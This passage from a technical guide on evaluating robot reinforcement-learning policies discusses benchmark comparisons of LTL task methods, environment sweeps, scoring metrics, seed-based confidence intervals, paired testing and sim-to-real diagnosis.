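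Guo and colleagues compared five methods, which differ mainly in how the policy receives the task:

- LTL2Action encodes the grammatical structure of the formula.
- RAD-embeddings encodes an automaton, a chart of the stages of the task and the events that lead from one stage to the next.
- GCRL-LTL searches the automaton for a good route and pursues the goals along it.
- DeepLTL gives the policy a whole sequence of goals, each with the zones to avoid on the way.
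- GenZ-LTL gives the policy only the current goal and the zones to avoid.

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) introduced GenZ-LTL a year before the benchmark, so the benchmark's creators were also testing their own method. They used the official code for the other four methods and gave all five the same policy and critic networks. This makes the comparison fairer, though a network that suits one method may not suit the others. Each method trained for 15 million steps, and each result is an average over five seeds, with 100 episodes per seed.

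### Familiar and unseen formulas

In each world, the main test uses five familiar formulas, drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks, and five unseen ones. The table gives success rates on the familiar formulas, then on the unseen ones. The last column gives the share of Zone episodes in which the agent broke a safety rule.

| Method | Letter | Zone | Arm | Violations in Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
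| LTL2Action | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% | 21% → 40% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% | 9% → 11% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% | 6% → 15% |
| DeepLTL | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% | 9% → 13% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% | 1% → 1% |

GenZ-LTL lost at most four points, while LTL2Action failed almost completely on unseen formulas. This is probably because even a long, unfamiliar formula breaks down into single goals of a familiar kind, and GenZ-LTL's policy processes only one goal at a time. LTL2Action processes the whole formula, so a new structure produces an input unlike those in training.

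However, the unseen formulas are also longer. In Zone, the familiar formulas require two or three zone visits (2.6 on average), while the unseen ones all require five. Even a policy that interprets the formulas correctly has more chances to fail over five visits. If every visit is equally likely to succeed, a policy with a success rate of s on the familiar formulas should have a success rate of s^(5/2.6) on the unseen ones.

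This predicts a success rate of 72% for DeepLTL and 96% for GenZ-LTL, and the actual rates were 71% and 96%. Formula length alone can therefore explain their losses in Zone, without any failure to generalise. RAD-embeddings reached 69% against a predicted 85%, and LTL2Action reached 4% against a predicted 35%, so these methods probably did have trouble with the new formulas. The calculation is rough because later visits may be harder than earlier ones and a long task can run into the time limit. Most of GCRL-LTL's extra failures in Zone were episodes that ended in neither success nor a violation, which rose from 6% to 26%.

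Adding short unseen formulas and long familiar ones to the benchmark's two groups would cross novelty with length and separate the two explanations. Guo and colleagues crossed task length with the number of alternatives at each stage in the Letter world. With no alternatives, LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL succeeded less often as the number of letters to reach rose from 2 to 10. When the tasks also listed letters to avoid, even GenZ-LTL succeeded less often as the tasks became more complex.

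Safety was especially hard to maintain in tasks that never end. When the robot in Zone had to keep returning to two zones while avoiding the other two, GCRL-LTL broke a safety rule in 46% of episodes, DeepLTL in 34% and GenZ-LTL in 4%. Even a small risk per visit adds up over a long episode. GenZ-LTL treats the zones to avoid as a constraint during training, whereas the other two methods use a threshold to judge which goals are safe to pursue, and a threshold that suits one formula may not suit another.

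### The environment sweep

An appendix to the SpecRLBench paper changes the robot, the sensors and the surroundings while using only the familiar formulas. Success fell and violations rose along each of these comparisons:

- from Point to Car to Ant;
- from LiDAR to a forward-facing camera;
- from a view of the whole grid to a limited view;
- from still zones to moving ones;
- from arm tasks that restrict only the gripper to tasks that restrict the gripper and the arm.

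Guo and colleagues conclude that existing methods scale poorly to more complex environments. The consistent direction of the results is useful evidence that these variants are harder, and a designer who finds the basic version too easy can choose among them. But each comparison changes something different, and most do not test whether a trained policy still performs well after a change.

| Comparison | World | What else differs | What the drop can measure |
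|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Car, Ant | Zone | Sensor inputs and actions | How hard each robot is to learn in 15 million steps |
| LiDAR, camera | Zone | Size of the input, type of network, field of view | How hard it is to learn from images, mixed with missing information |
| Whole grid, limited view | Letter | Possibly the size and layout of the input | The effect of a shorter view in a grid game |
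| Still zones, moving zones | Zone | Possibly the training | Difficulty or transfer, depending on how the policies trained |
| Gripper only, gripper and arm | Arm | The safety rule and the observations | How much harder the stricter task is |

Each robot needs its own policy here, and Ant has to learn to walk within the same 15 million steps that the wheeled robots can use to learn to navigate. A formula with no zones to avoid, such as F b, could serve as the empty-arena test of how much of Ant's difficulty comes from walking.

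The sensor results are hard to combine into one conclusion about partial observability. The camera test removes information and greatly enlarges the input at the same time. The limited-view test keeps a grid, but its agent has no momentum and cannot skid. A performance drop in Letter therefore does not predict how much a shorter LiDAR range would hurt the car's performance.

In the arm tasks, the stricter mode changes what counts as success. Under the gripper-only rule, the arm can pass through a forbidden region as long as the gripper stays out, but in the stricter mode the same movement is a violation. A policy could therefore move identically in both modes and score lower in the stricter one.

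Guo and colleagues do not state in the paper whether they retrained the policies for moving zones, so the published training code is worth checking before citing the result as a retraining sweep or as zero-shot transfer.

Moving zones also make the environment partially observable, because the networks that the paper describes receive one LiDAR scan at a time, and a single scan doesn't show the zones' velocities. A tester could separate the effect of hidden velocity from that of faster-changing surroundings by testing policies with and without the zones' velocities as input, on both still and moving zones. If providing the velocities recovered most of the performance lost to movement, a policy with memory would be worth trying.

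The number of robots is a clearer case, because Guo and colleagues state that they trained policies on one robot and ran them on several without further training. On tasks that required cooperation, GenZ-LTL succeeded 69% of the time, DeepLTL 51% and GCRL-LTL 44%. Collisions between robots did not count, so these results show how well the methods divide up a task but not whether the robots can avoid hitting each other.

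The sweep combines robots with sensors but varies the other factors separately, and it never combines a harder environment with unseen formulas. It therefore cannot show whether moving zones are a bigger problem for Ant than for Point, or whether a method that handles new formulas on an easy robot also handles them on a difficult one. Testing every combination of three robots, two sensors and still or moving zones would take 12 conditions, or 300 training runs and 4.5 billion steps with five methods and five seeds. Training only with still zones and testing each policy with both still and moving zones would halve the number of training runs and measure transfer to moving zones.

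### Visibility crossed with random motion

*Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards* (Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues, October 2026) is a smaller study with the complete two-by-two design that SpecRLBench lacks. It varies both how much of the world a robot observes and how predictably its obstacles move. The robot is a point that crosses a 100-by-50-unit field. At each step it moves one unit and can turn by up to 45 degrees, but it cannot stop or slow down. Rotating wedges, like the spray from lawn sprinklers, sweep across its path, and touching one ends the episode.

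Every wedge turns at 10 degrees per second in the predictable conditions, while in the random ones its speed drifts between 5 and 15 degrees per second, changing slightly at random at each step. The robot observes either the whole field or only what lies within 20 units. Iceland and colleagues ran 1,000 scenarios in each of the four conditions, using a separate PPO policy for each condition. The policies received images of the surroundings and had no memory.

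| PPO success rate | Full view | Limited view | Loss from limited view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable hazards | 85.3% | 81.3% | 4.0 points |
| Random hazards | 76.3% | 75.9% | 0.4 points |
| Loss from randomness | 9.0 points | 5.4 points | |

The interaction is 75.9 − 76.3 − 81.3 + 85.3 = +3.6 points. Limiting the view reduced performance less when the hazards were random, so the two changes together reduced it by less than the sum of their separate effects.

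A plausible reason is that seeing a distant wedge is less useful when it will turn by an unpredictable amount before the robot gets there. The robot needs at least 20 steps to reach anything outside its limited view. If each step lasts one second, the random changes in speed make a wedge's angle uncertain by about 25 degrees after 20 steps. When hazards are predictable, seeing distant wedges lets the policy choose a route around them long before it reaches them.

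The interaction may also be due to chance. With 1,000 independent scenarios per condition, its 95% interval runs from about −1.4 to 8.6 points, which includes zero. An interaction combines the errors of four scores, so its standard error is about twice that of one score. The interval also does not account for differences between training runs, and Iceland and colleagues do not report more than one trained policy per condition.

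#### Which factor matters more

Iceland and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about how the obstacles will move matters more than partial observability. For the learned policy, their results support this at the levels they chose, but those levels are not equivalent. Randomness reduced performance more than the limited view did in every comparison. However, a view of 20 units gives the robot 20 steps of warning, and a wedge turning at 10 degrees per second completes more than half a rotation in 20 seconds. A view of 5 units could easily have reduced performance more than the randomness did. Ranking the two factors requires testing several levels of each, or levels that match the robot's sensors and the obstacles it will meet in use.

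When Iceland and colleagues reduced the reward for reaching the goal and increased the reward for progress, success with a full view and predictable hazards fell from 85% to 75%, a slightly larger drop than randomness caused with a full view. If a benchmark reports results for only one reward design, readers may mistake a poorly suited reward for a difficult condition.

#### Why the planners' scores do not give an interaction

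The study also tested hand-written planners. One was A* search, which finds a shortest route through a grid of positions, headings and times. With predictable hazards, it succeeded in 100% of scenarios with a full view and 96.4% with a limited one. Every scenario was therefore solvable, so impossible layouts did not cause the PPO policy's failures in 14.7% of them.

A* requires the hazards' future movements as input, so Iceland and colleagues used a different planner, UCT, in the random conditions. UCT samples possible futures and chooses the action that leads to good ones. Its success depended heavily on how long it ran before each decision.

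| Method with random hazards | Longest time per decision | Full view | Limited view |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | 0.002 s | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| UCT | 0.01 s | 14.0% | 13.8% |
| UCT | 0.1 s | 52.1% | 53.4% |
| UCT | 1 s | 75.6% | 74.8% |
| PPO | under 0.003 s | 76.3% | 75.9% |

PPO matched the slowest version of UCT while choosing its actions hundreds of times faster, which is a strong result for a robot that cannot pause to plan. Its routes were also shorter, at about 152 steps with a full view compared with 199. The comparison leaves out the computation needed to train PPO, whereas UCT needs no training.

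The difference between A*'s 100% and UCT's 75.6% does not isolate the effect of randomness, because the algorithm and its computing time changed along with the hazards. UCT was also very sensitive to its settings. With one second per decision, it succeeded 75.6% of the time when it chose an action every five steps and 15.6% when it chose one at every step. Measuring an interaction requires the same method in all four conditions, and only PPO was tested that way here. The effect of the limited view on UCT can still be measured within the random conditions, and it was small at every time budget, as it was for PPO.

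#### Unequal training and a cheaper second test

Iceland and colleagues did not train the four PPO policies for the same number of steps. The policy for a full view and predictable hazards had 120 million steps. They then used 80 million more for each of the other three conditions, so those policies had 200 million in total. If another 80 million steps had raised the first policy's score, both separate losses and the positive interaction would have been larger. Giving the first policy the same additional training would remove this problem.

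The experiment retrains the policy for each condition, so it does not show how a robot trained among predictable hazards would perform among random ones. Testing the first policy in the other three conditions would show this and require 3,000 more episodes. By comparison, training all four policies took 360 million steps, or about 180 hours at the speed the study reports.

Before such a test, the tester should use one brightness scale for the images in all four conditions and retrain the first policy with it. A wedge always has a brightness of 1 in the predictable conditions, but in the random ones its brightness varies from 1/3 to 1, apparently in proportion to its speed. A wedge turning at 10 degrees per second would then have a brightness of 1 in the predictable conditions and 2/3 in the random ones, so the test would give the first policy unfamiliar images as well as unfamiliar motion.

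## Score the runs and state the uncertainty

A finished sweep produces a record of each episode's policy, condition, length and ending. Different summaries of the same record can rank different policies first, and a small difference between scores may be due to chance.

### What each score can hide

Every episode should have exactly one outcome. The outcome is a success if the robot completes the task without breaking a safety rule, a violation if it breaks one, and a timeout if it does neither. The three rates then add up to 100%. If episodes continue after a violation, the benchmark must have a rule for counting a car that touches the forbidden green zone and then reaches the blue goal.

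In the table, J is the average of whichever score the benchmark uses.

| Score | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of episodes that end in success | Whether the failures were harmless or dangerous |
| Violation rate | Share that end in a violation | How serious the violations were, and whether the robot avoided them by barely moving |
| Timeout rate | Share that end in neither | Whether the robot was stuck or only slow |
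| Return | Total reward in an episode, averaged over episodes | Which events produced the total |
| Normalised score | (J − J_low) / (J_high − J_low), where J_low and J_high are reference scores | How far apart the references are |
| Retained share | J in the changed condition / J in the normal one | How good the policy was to begin with |
| Worst-condition score | Lowest J in any tested condition | How the policy did everywhere else |

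A safe policy and a dangerous one can have the same average return. If the car earns +1 for reaching the blue zone and −1 for entering a forbidden one, a policy with 60% successes, 20% violations and 20% timeouts has an average return of 0.4 before discounting, the same as a policy with 40% successes, no violations and 60% timeouts.

Like the generalisation gap, the retained share can hide poor performance, because a policy that succeeds 10% of the time everywhere retains 100% of its performance. It can also make a serious change look small. If success falls from 98% to 96%, the policy retains about 98% of its performance but fails twice as often. When performance is measured by returns, the share also depends on where zero sits on the scale. A fall from 50 to 40 retains 80%, but if the designer adds a fixed bonus of 50 to every episode, the same policy retains 90%.

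A tester can use half of the runs to find the worst condition and the other half to score it, which limits the effect of bad luck on the worst-condition score.

### Fewer steps from a worse policy

Papers often report the average number of steps to completion, which they can compute only for successful episodes. Suppose the blue zone is near the car in 100 episodes and far away in another 100. The car needs 200 steps to reach a near zone and 600 to reach a far one.

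| | Near zones reached | Far zones reached | Success rate | Average steps in successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 100 | 80 | 90% | 378 |
| New policy | 100 | 20 | 60% | 267 |

The new policy looks faster only because it fails on most of the long trips. Something similar may have happened in the Letter world, where Guo and colleagues found that LTL2Action had the lowest success rate on familiar formulas (59%) but also took the fewest steps (6.5). They treat step counts as a secondary measure for this reason.

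One remedy is to compare steps only in scenarios that both policies completed. Another is to count each failure as the full time limit, here 1,000 steps, which gives averages of 440 steps for the old policy and 560 for the new one. These averages depend on the limit. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) found that shorter time limits made one algorithm's average performance look better and its runs look more consistent.

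### Choosing the conditions in an average

The invented dry-floor policy from earlier succeeded 96%, 55% and 12% of the time at frictions of 0.8 (dry), 0.4 (damp) and 0.2 (wet), an average of 54%. If the tester adds two more dry floors on which it also succeeds 96% of the time, the average rises to 71%. If the warehouse floor is dry 90% of the time, damp 8% and wet 2%, the average weighted by those shares is 91%. All three averages are correct, but only the last estimates how often the car would succeed in this warehouse, and it doesn't show the 12% success rate on wet floors.

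*The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), showed that the choice of conditions can reverse a ranking. They compared four learned traffic-light controllers with two conventional ones on 164 intersections from Salt Lake City, weighted by how common each type was. They measured delay relative to an untuned controller with fixed timings, so lower scores were better.

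A learned controller called IPPO scored 0.84 on a single intersection from an existing benchmark. Over the 164 intersections, it scored 1.7, the worst of the six controllers. The two conventional ones both beat all four learned ones. On the pole-balancing task, four learning methods tied with perfect scores on the usual version but performed differently across 576 versions.

The researchers trained a new policy for every intersection, so the failures were in learning rather than transfer. They warn against using the result as evidence against reinforcement learning for traffic lights, but it is good evidence that one convenient test condition can't represent a whole task.

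Testing every condition can take many runs, so Jayawardana and colleagues also grouped similar intersections and tested one from each group, weighting each result by the group's share. This gave reasonably accurate estimates when they tested half the intersections.

### Episodes do not replace training seeds

Suppose a method succeeds in 85% of episodes, with five training seeds and 100 episodes per seed. If a tester treats all 500 episodes as independent, the 95% confidence interval is

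85 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500) × 100 = 85 ± 3 points.

This would be right if all 500 episodes came from independently trained policies. In fact there are only five policies, and every episode from a badly trained one shares its faults. With a standard deviation of 6 points between the seeds' success rates, the interval for the method's average is

85 ± 2.776 × 6 / √5 = 85 ± 7 points.

The multiplier 2.776 comes from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of seeds. It is larger than 1.96 because five values give only a rough estimate of the spread. With three seeds, the multiplier would be 4.303 and the interval ±15 points.

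This calculation depends on what "±" means. The example uses the 0.85 ± 0.06 that Guo and colleagues report for GCRL-LTL in Zone and assumes that 0.06 is the standard deviation between seeds, although "±" isn't defined in their table. If 0.06 were the standard error (the standard deviation divided by √5), the interval would be about ±17 points.

Adding training seeds reduces the uncertainty more than adding test episodes. Even if all five policies were equally good, testing each on 100 episodes would produce a standard deviation of about 3.6 points between their scores. The rest of the observed 6-point standard deviation, √(6² − 3.6²) = 4.8 points, comes from training, and more test episodes would not reduce it.

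| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | ±7.4 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | ±6.1 points |
| 10 | 50 | ±5.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | ±4.3 points |

Episodes are the right unit when the claim is about one frozen policy, such as the one a warehouse is about to install. Testing that policy takes many episodes, especially for safety, because a policy with no violations in 100 episodes could still have a true violation rate of about 3%.

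### Failed training runs

A confidence interval describes uncertainty about an average, so it shrinks as the number of seeds grows, even though the difference between good and bad training runs does not. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. In about two thirds of cases, the runs' scores did not follow a bell curve. When PPO learned to swing up a pendulum, 30% of the runs failed, but the range of the mean plus or minus one standard deviation did not include their scores.

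Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, divided by the range of possible scores. Patterson and colleagues prefer a tolerance interval, which widens the percentile range to allow for the limited number of runs. A 95% tolerance interval for the middle 90% of runs needs at least 46 runs if nothing is assumed about the shape of the distribution. With five seeds, printing all five scores is simpler and more honest.

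A small sample can also miss the failures. In one task that Patterson and colleagues studied, about 5% of runs did very badly, so ten runs would include no failure about 60% of the time. The average would then be too high and the interval too narrow. They needed about 30 runs to estimate the average for that task accurately.

#### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap gives an interval without assuming a bell curve. A program draws n scores at random from the n seed scores, with repeats allowed, and computes their mean. It does this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the means form the interval. Patterson and colleagues recommend this method for most comparisons but note that it usually needs more data. For the five seeds in the example, it would give roughly ±5 points instead of ±7, which is too narrow because five scores represent the full distribution poorly.

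In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues estimate uncertainty on benchmarks with many tasks by resampling runs separately within each task and then computing the overall score. In their tests on 26 video games, the resulting confidence intervals were good with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

Their procedure suits a retraining sweep, where each score comes from a different policy. In a zero-shot sweep, every policy has a score in every condition, and a poorly trained policy may do badly in all of them. The program should therefore draw policies and keep all of each policy's scores together.

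#### Interquartile means

The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it because it is less sensitive than the mean to a few extreme scores and needs fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement.

The interquartile mean can also discard the most important results. If six of eight seeds succeed 90% of the time and two succeed 10% of the time, the mean is 70% but the interquartile mean is 90%. Patterson and colleagues warn that leaving out failed runs ignores an algorithm's faults. If the tester pools scores from several conditions in a robustness sweep, the discarded lowest quarter may come mostly from the hardest conditions, which are the reason for running the sweep.

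A performance profile avoids this by plotting the share of runs that score above each threshold. If two methods' curves cross, which method looks better depends on the threshold. Agarwal and colleagues also estimate the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another on a randomly chosen task. On Procgen, a set of 16 games for testing generalisation, this chance was only 50–70% for several published improvements.

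### Compare policies on the same scenarios

A tester can often detect smaller differences between two policies by running both on the same scenarios, as in the paired tests by Chen and colleagues. Suppose two frozen policies attempt the same 200 scenarios. Both succeed in 150 and both fail in 24. Policy A alone succeeds in 20, and policy B alone in 6, so A's success rate is 85% and B's is 78%.

Ignoring the pairing gives a difference of 7 ± 8 points, a range that includes zero, while using it gives 7 ± 5 points. McNemar's test uses only the 26 scenarios in which the policies had different outcomes, because the others don't indicate which policy is better. If the policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would occur about one time in a hundred.

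Obstacles that react to the robot won't follow the same paths for both policies, but the tester can still match their starting positions and random draws. The result applies only to these two policies. To draw conclusions about the methods that trained them, the tester still needs several training seeds per method.

Pairing also helps to measure a drop in performance. Suppose five policies succeed 92%, 88%, 84%, 80% and 76% of the time on a dry floor, and 83%, 77%, 75%, 70% and 65% on a wet one. Treating these as two unrelated groups gives a drop of 10 ± 10 points. Subtracting each policy's wet score from its own dry score gives drops of 9, 11, 9, 10 and 11 points, or 10 ± 1.2. The paired uncertainty is smaller because the policies differ widely in quality but lose almost the same number of points on the wet floor.

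Good policies are especially hard to compare because they rarely fail. Paxton (2026) quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna as saying that "evaluation is the bottleneck", because a clear signal takes so long to get once models work fairly well. For example, if two policies succeed 95% and 97% of the time, each needs about 740 unpaired episodes before the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point difference excludes zero.

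### Many comparisons and selected results

A sweep of five methods across 12 conditions gives 120 comparisons between pairs of methods. If all the methods were equally good, about six of those comparisons would still be expected to show a false difference at the 5% significance level.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection against even one false positive. It sorts m results from the smallest p-value to the largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the reported differences, which suits a broad search for factors to study further.

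These corrections widen intervals considerably when there are few seeds. For ten comparisons with five seeds each, Bonferroni intervals are about twice as wide as ordinary ones. It is better to choose one or two main comparisons before running the sweep and label the rest as exploratory. Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests because such tests reduce a result to a yes or no. They prefer to report the size of an improvement with its interval.

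Selecting the best result creates a similar problem. If a tester tries 20 equally good settings of one method, each with five seeds as in the earlier example, the best will look about five points better than it is. Patterson and colleagues recommend rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds and trying the same number of settings for every method.

Results also depend on when in training a run is scored. Agarwal and colleagues found that CURL, a method for learning to play video games, appeared to beat an older method, DER, partly because CURL's paper reported the highest score reached during training instead of the final one. When DER was also scored by its highest result, it did far better than CURL's published result.

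### Vinitsky's case against current benchmarks

Good statistics can show that one method beat another on a benchmark, but not that it would do so elsewhere. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that this is why researchers still use variants of PPO a decade later. In his view, every paper on a new algorithm implies that its results will carry over to some unnamed "hidden challenge problem". The field has no agreed way to turn benchmark scores into a ranking that supports this claim, so readers take the paper's idea and ignore its numbers. They trust PPO because it has already worked in games, robotics and language models.

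The case for standard benchmarks is that separate tests are even harder to learn from. For example, Chen and colleagues used the common tests in RobustRLlib to show that a method's stated target poorly predicted where it would do best, which separate papers could not easily have shown.

A common test still does not solve Vinitsky's problem. In the traffic-light study, rankings failed to carry over even within one task. Patterson and colleagues think it is almost never feasible to show that one algorithm is generally better than another, because nobody has defined the full set of problems.

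Vinitsky's own remedy is to test on a very large number of benchmarks and keep the changes that improve on the previous best under an agreed ranking rule. Fast simulators such as PufferLib would make this practical. He admits that the benchmarks might still not resemble the problems people care about, and that fast simulation favours algorithms that spend most of their time collecting experience over those that spend it updating the network. The first weakness is more serious, because adding tasks that don't resemble those problems makes the average score more precise without making it more relevant.

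His argument is stronger against a claim that a method is robust in general than against a sweep for a particular robot, where the challenge problem need not be hidden. A warehouse operator can measure the floors, the loads and people's walking speeds, and a benchmark can cover those ranges and weight them by use. His explanation for PPO's continued use is plausible but untested, since he offers no data on how researchers choose algorithms, and PPO's simplicity and widely available code may matter just as much.

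### What a report of a sweep should contain

- The claim under test: retraining, zero-shot transfer or adaptation, with the number of policies trained.
- Every factor and value used in training and in testing, with the reason for choosing them.
- What each policy observes, including whether it receives the context.
- The exact rules for success, violation and timeout, and the time limit.
- All three rates in every condition, before any average, and the weights behind each average.
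- The reference scores, including specialists where possible, and the formula for any normalised score.
- The number of seeds and of episodes per seed, each seed's score, and the meaning of every "±".
- The training steps for each method, the number of settings tried, and the rule for choosing which version of the policy to score.
- Whether the policies faced the same scenarios, with intervals for the differences between them.
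- The main comparisons chosen in advance, the number of others, and any correction for them.
- The code, the simulator version and the record of individual episodes, so that readers can compute other scores.

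## Find the cause of a drop and check it on physical robots

Once a drop in score is too large to be chance, the tester has to find the cause. A car that succeeds less often on a wet floor may have been given layouts that no controller could solve. It may also need more training than the budget allows, lack information that matters on a slippery surface, or have learned behavior that suits only a dry floor. The tester can check these explanations with an extra run for each.

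| Possible cause | Run to add in the new condition | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing could succeed there | A planner that knows the full state and every obstacle's future path | The planner fails too |
| The condition is slower to learn | A specialist with several times the training | Its score is still rising when the usual budget runs out |
| Information is missing | A specialist that receives the full state | It does much better than a specialist with the normal sensors |
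| The policy does not transfer | A specialist with the normal sensors and budget | It does much better than the transferred policy |

The planner only has to show whether a route exists, so it doesn't matter if it is far too slow to use on a moving robot. A* search, for example, took 39 seconds on average to plan a route in tests by Iceland and colleagues, but it solved every scenario with predictable hazards.

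### Split the drop with a specialist

Let A be the policy's score in its original condition, B its score in the new condition, and C the score of a specialist trained in the new condition. Subtracting C and adding it back gives

A − B = (A − C) + (C − B).

The first part, A − C, is the loss that remains even when a policy trains in the new condition. The second part, C − B, is the loss from having trained somewhere else. With the invented scores A = 0.90, B = 0.40 and C = 0.70,

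0.90 − 0.40 = (0.90 − 0.70) + (0.70 − 0.40) = 0.20 + 0.30.

Of the 50 points lost, 20 come from a harder condition and 30 from poor transfer. This split is fair only if both policies use the same algorithm, network and sensors, and the tester trains each with several seeds.

C also depends on how long the specialist trains. In this table, also invented, the original policy trained for 15 million steps and its scores never change.

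| Specialist's training | C | Harder condition, A − C | Poor transfer, C − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million steps | 0.35 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 15 million steps | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 60 million steps | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The split between A − C and C − B depends on the specialist's training budget, so a paper could report almost any split by choosing that budget. The natural choice is to give the specialist the same budget as the original policy and add one longer run to show how much of A − C is due to slow learning. Here the longer run recovers 15 of the 20 points. A negative C − B usually means the specialist trained badly, as with the tallest humanoid in Spraggett's experiment.

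Any error in C moves points from one part of the split to the other. If C is uncertain by 7 points, the parts could be 13 and 37 or 27 and 23, although the total stays at 50.

The other runs can help separate the specialist's own failures by cause. Suppose the ordinary specialist scores 0.70, failing in 30% of episodes, while a specialist with the full state scores 0.82 and the planner scores 0.98. Of those 30 percentage points, at most 2 come from unsolvable layouts and about 12 come from missing information. The other 16 are failures of learning that more training or a better method might fix. The 12 is approximate because the full state can also make learning easier.

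If two methods score equally in training, the cause of a later difference between them is easier to find. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* argues that, because both of its main methods mastered the training robots, a later difference on new robots reflects generalisation and not basic ability.

### Read the failed episodes

Scores alone rarely identify the faulty behaviour. A log of position, speed, commands and distance to the nearest obstacle often can.

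| Failure | What the log shows | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The distance to an obstacle falls to zero | When the robot began to brake |
| Freezing | Speed stays near zero far from the goal | Whether a safe route existed, and whether any input was outside its training range |
| Falling | The body tilts or drops | Whether a foot slipped or a motor reached its limit just before |
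| Circling | The heading keeps turning but the distance to the goal barely changes | The robot's speed and its tightest possible turn |

Two collisions that end the same way can have different causes. If the car started braking 30 cm before the green zone but needed 51 cm, it misjudged the floor's grip or the zone's speed. If it never braked, it probably did not detect the zone.

A robot may circle because it can't turn tightly enough. A robot that moves at speed v and turns at no more than ω radians per second cannot follow a circle with a radius below v/ω. At 1 m/s and 1 radian per second, the minimum radius is 1 m, and halving the speed would reduce it to 0.5 m. A car that never slows down can therefore orbit a small blue zone until time runs out.

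Comparing types of failure can reveal a mismatch between a simulator and a robot that success rates don't show. *Zero-shot Whole-Body Manipulation with a Large-Scale Soft Robotic Torso* (2025) reports tests of a reinforcement-learned policy on one soft-bodied robot that lifts objects with its whole body. The policy succeeded in 94.1% of 1,000 simulated trials and 88% of 25 physical ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But the object slipped in 12% of the physical trials, compared with 3.4% in simulation. If slips were as rare on the robot as in simulation, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing three or more in 25 trials, so grip is the first thing to check in that simulator.

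Successful episodes also need watching. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) describes policies optimised in simulation for a Franka arm with a many-fingered hand. One unconstrained method scored highly in simulation but badly on the real arm. In a ball-pushing task, it had learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball by exploiting how the simulator computes contact. This counted as success in simulation, although it could damage a real hand.

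### When safety improves because the robot stops

A robot that barely moves has few chances to break a safety rule. Suppose the car attempts 100 episodes on each floor, with these invented results.

| | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 80 | 30 |
| Violations | 15 | 5 |
| Timeouts | 5 | 65 |
| Total distance driven | 800 m | 150 m |
| Violations per 100 m | 1.9 | 3.3 |

The car is almost twice as likely to break a rule on each metre it drives, even though the violation rate falls by two thirds. Most of that fall comes from the 65 episodes in which the car got stuck.

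Violations per metre can also mislead when obstacles are able to hit a parked robot, so violations per minute are useful as well. A report therefore needs to include the distance driven and the time taken, along with the three outcome rates.

### NavBench: three robots outside the simulator

All the diagnoses so far rely on the simulator behaving like the robot. *NavBench* (El-Hariry, Richard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does on three different machines: a floating platform that hovers on a cushion of air and moves by switching thrusters on and off, like a small spacecraft; the Kingfisher, a boat with two fixed propellers; and the Turtlebot2, a wheeled robot.

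They trained a PPO policy for each robot and task with five seeds, without tuning the settings. During training they varied the robot's mass, centre of mass and inertia, added noise to its actions and pushed it at random. The table gives simulated success rates over 4,096 runs for the three tasks later tried on hardware.

| Task | Floating platform | Kingfisher | Turtlebot2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position within 10 cm | 98.2% | 96.8% | 100% |
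| Reach a position and face the right way | 95.6% | – | 97.1% |
| Pass through a series of positions | 100% | 75.8% | 46.5% |

El-Hariry and colleagues say that the Turtlebot2 followed smooth paths but had trouble reaching every point within the time limit, so its 46.5% result does not mean that it drives badly. A run with a longer limit would show how many of these failures were due only to slowness.

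The physical tests used five trajectories for each of eight robot-task pairs, 40 in total. All three robots approached single targets, and several weaknesses seen in simulation reappeared. The Kingfisher's inertia delayed it between points, and the Turtlebot2 moved cautiously because it turns slowly on the spot. The simulator was therefore useful for predicting the kinds of problems each robot would have.

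The physical runs are much weaker evidence about how often the policies would succeed. El-Hariry and colleagues report distance and heading errors for these runs, not success rates, and five runs could not confirm a rate of 98%. Even five successes out of five would be compatible with a true rate of about 55%. Each policy also ran on the type of robot it had trained for, so these runs test transfer from simulation to hardware, not transfer between types of robot.

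### Moving a real table by 6 mm

A tester can also run a small sweep on hardware. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation* (Hughes, 2026) describes a policy that learned in simulation to pick up objects with a rigid gripper. It was tested on the real robot with both that gripper and a compliant one, which gives way slightly on contact. The policy had never trained with the compliant gripper.

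When the table was 6 mm higher than expected, the rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7% of trials and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. The compliant gripper lifted the object in 63.3% of trials and triggered a stop in 16.7%. Because the compliant gripper also lifted more often, its lower stop rate did not come from inactivity.

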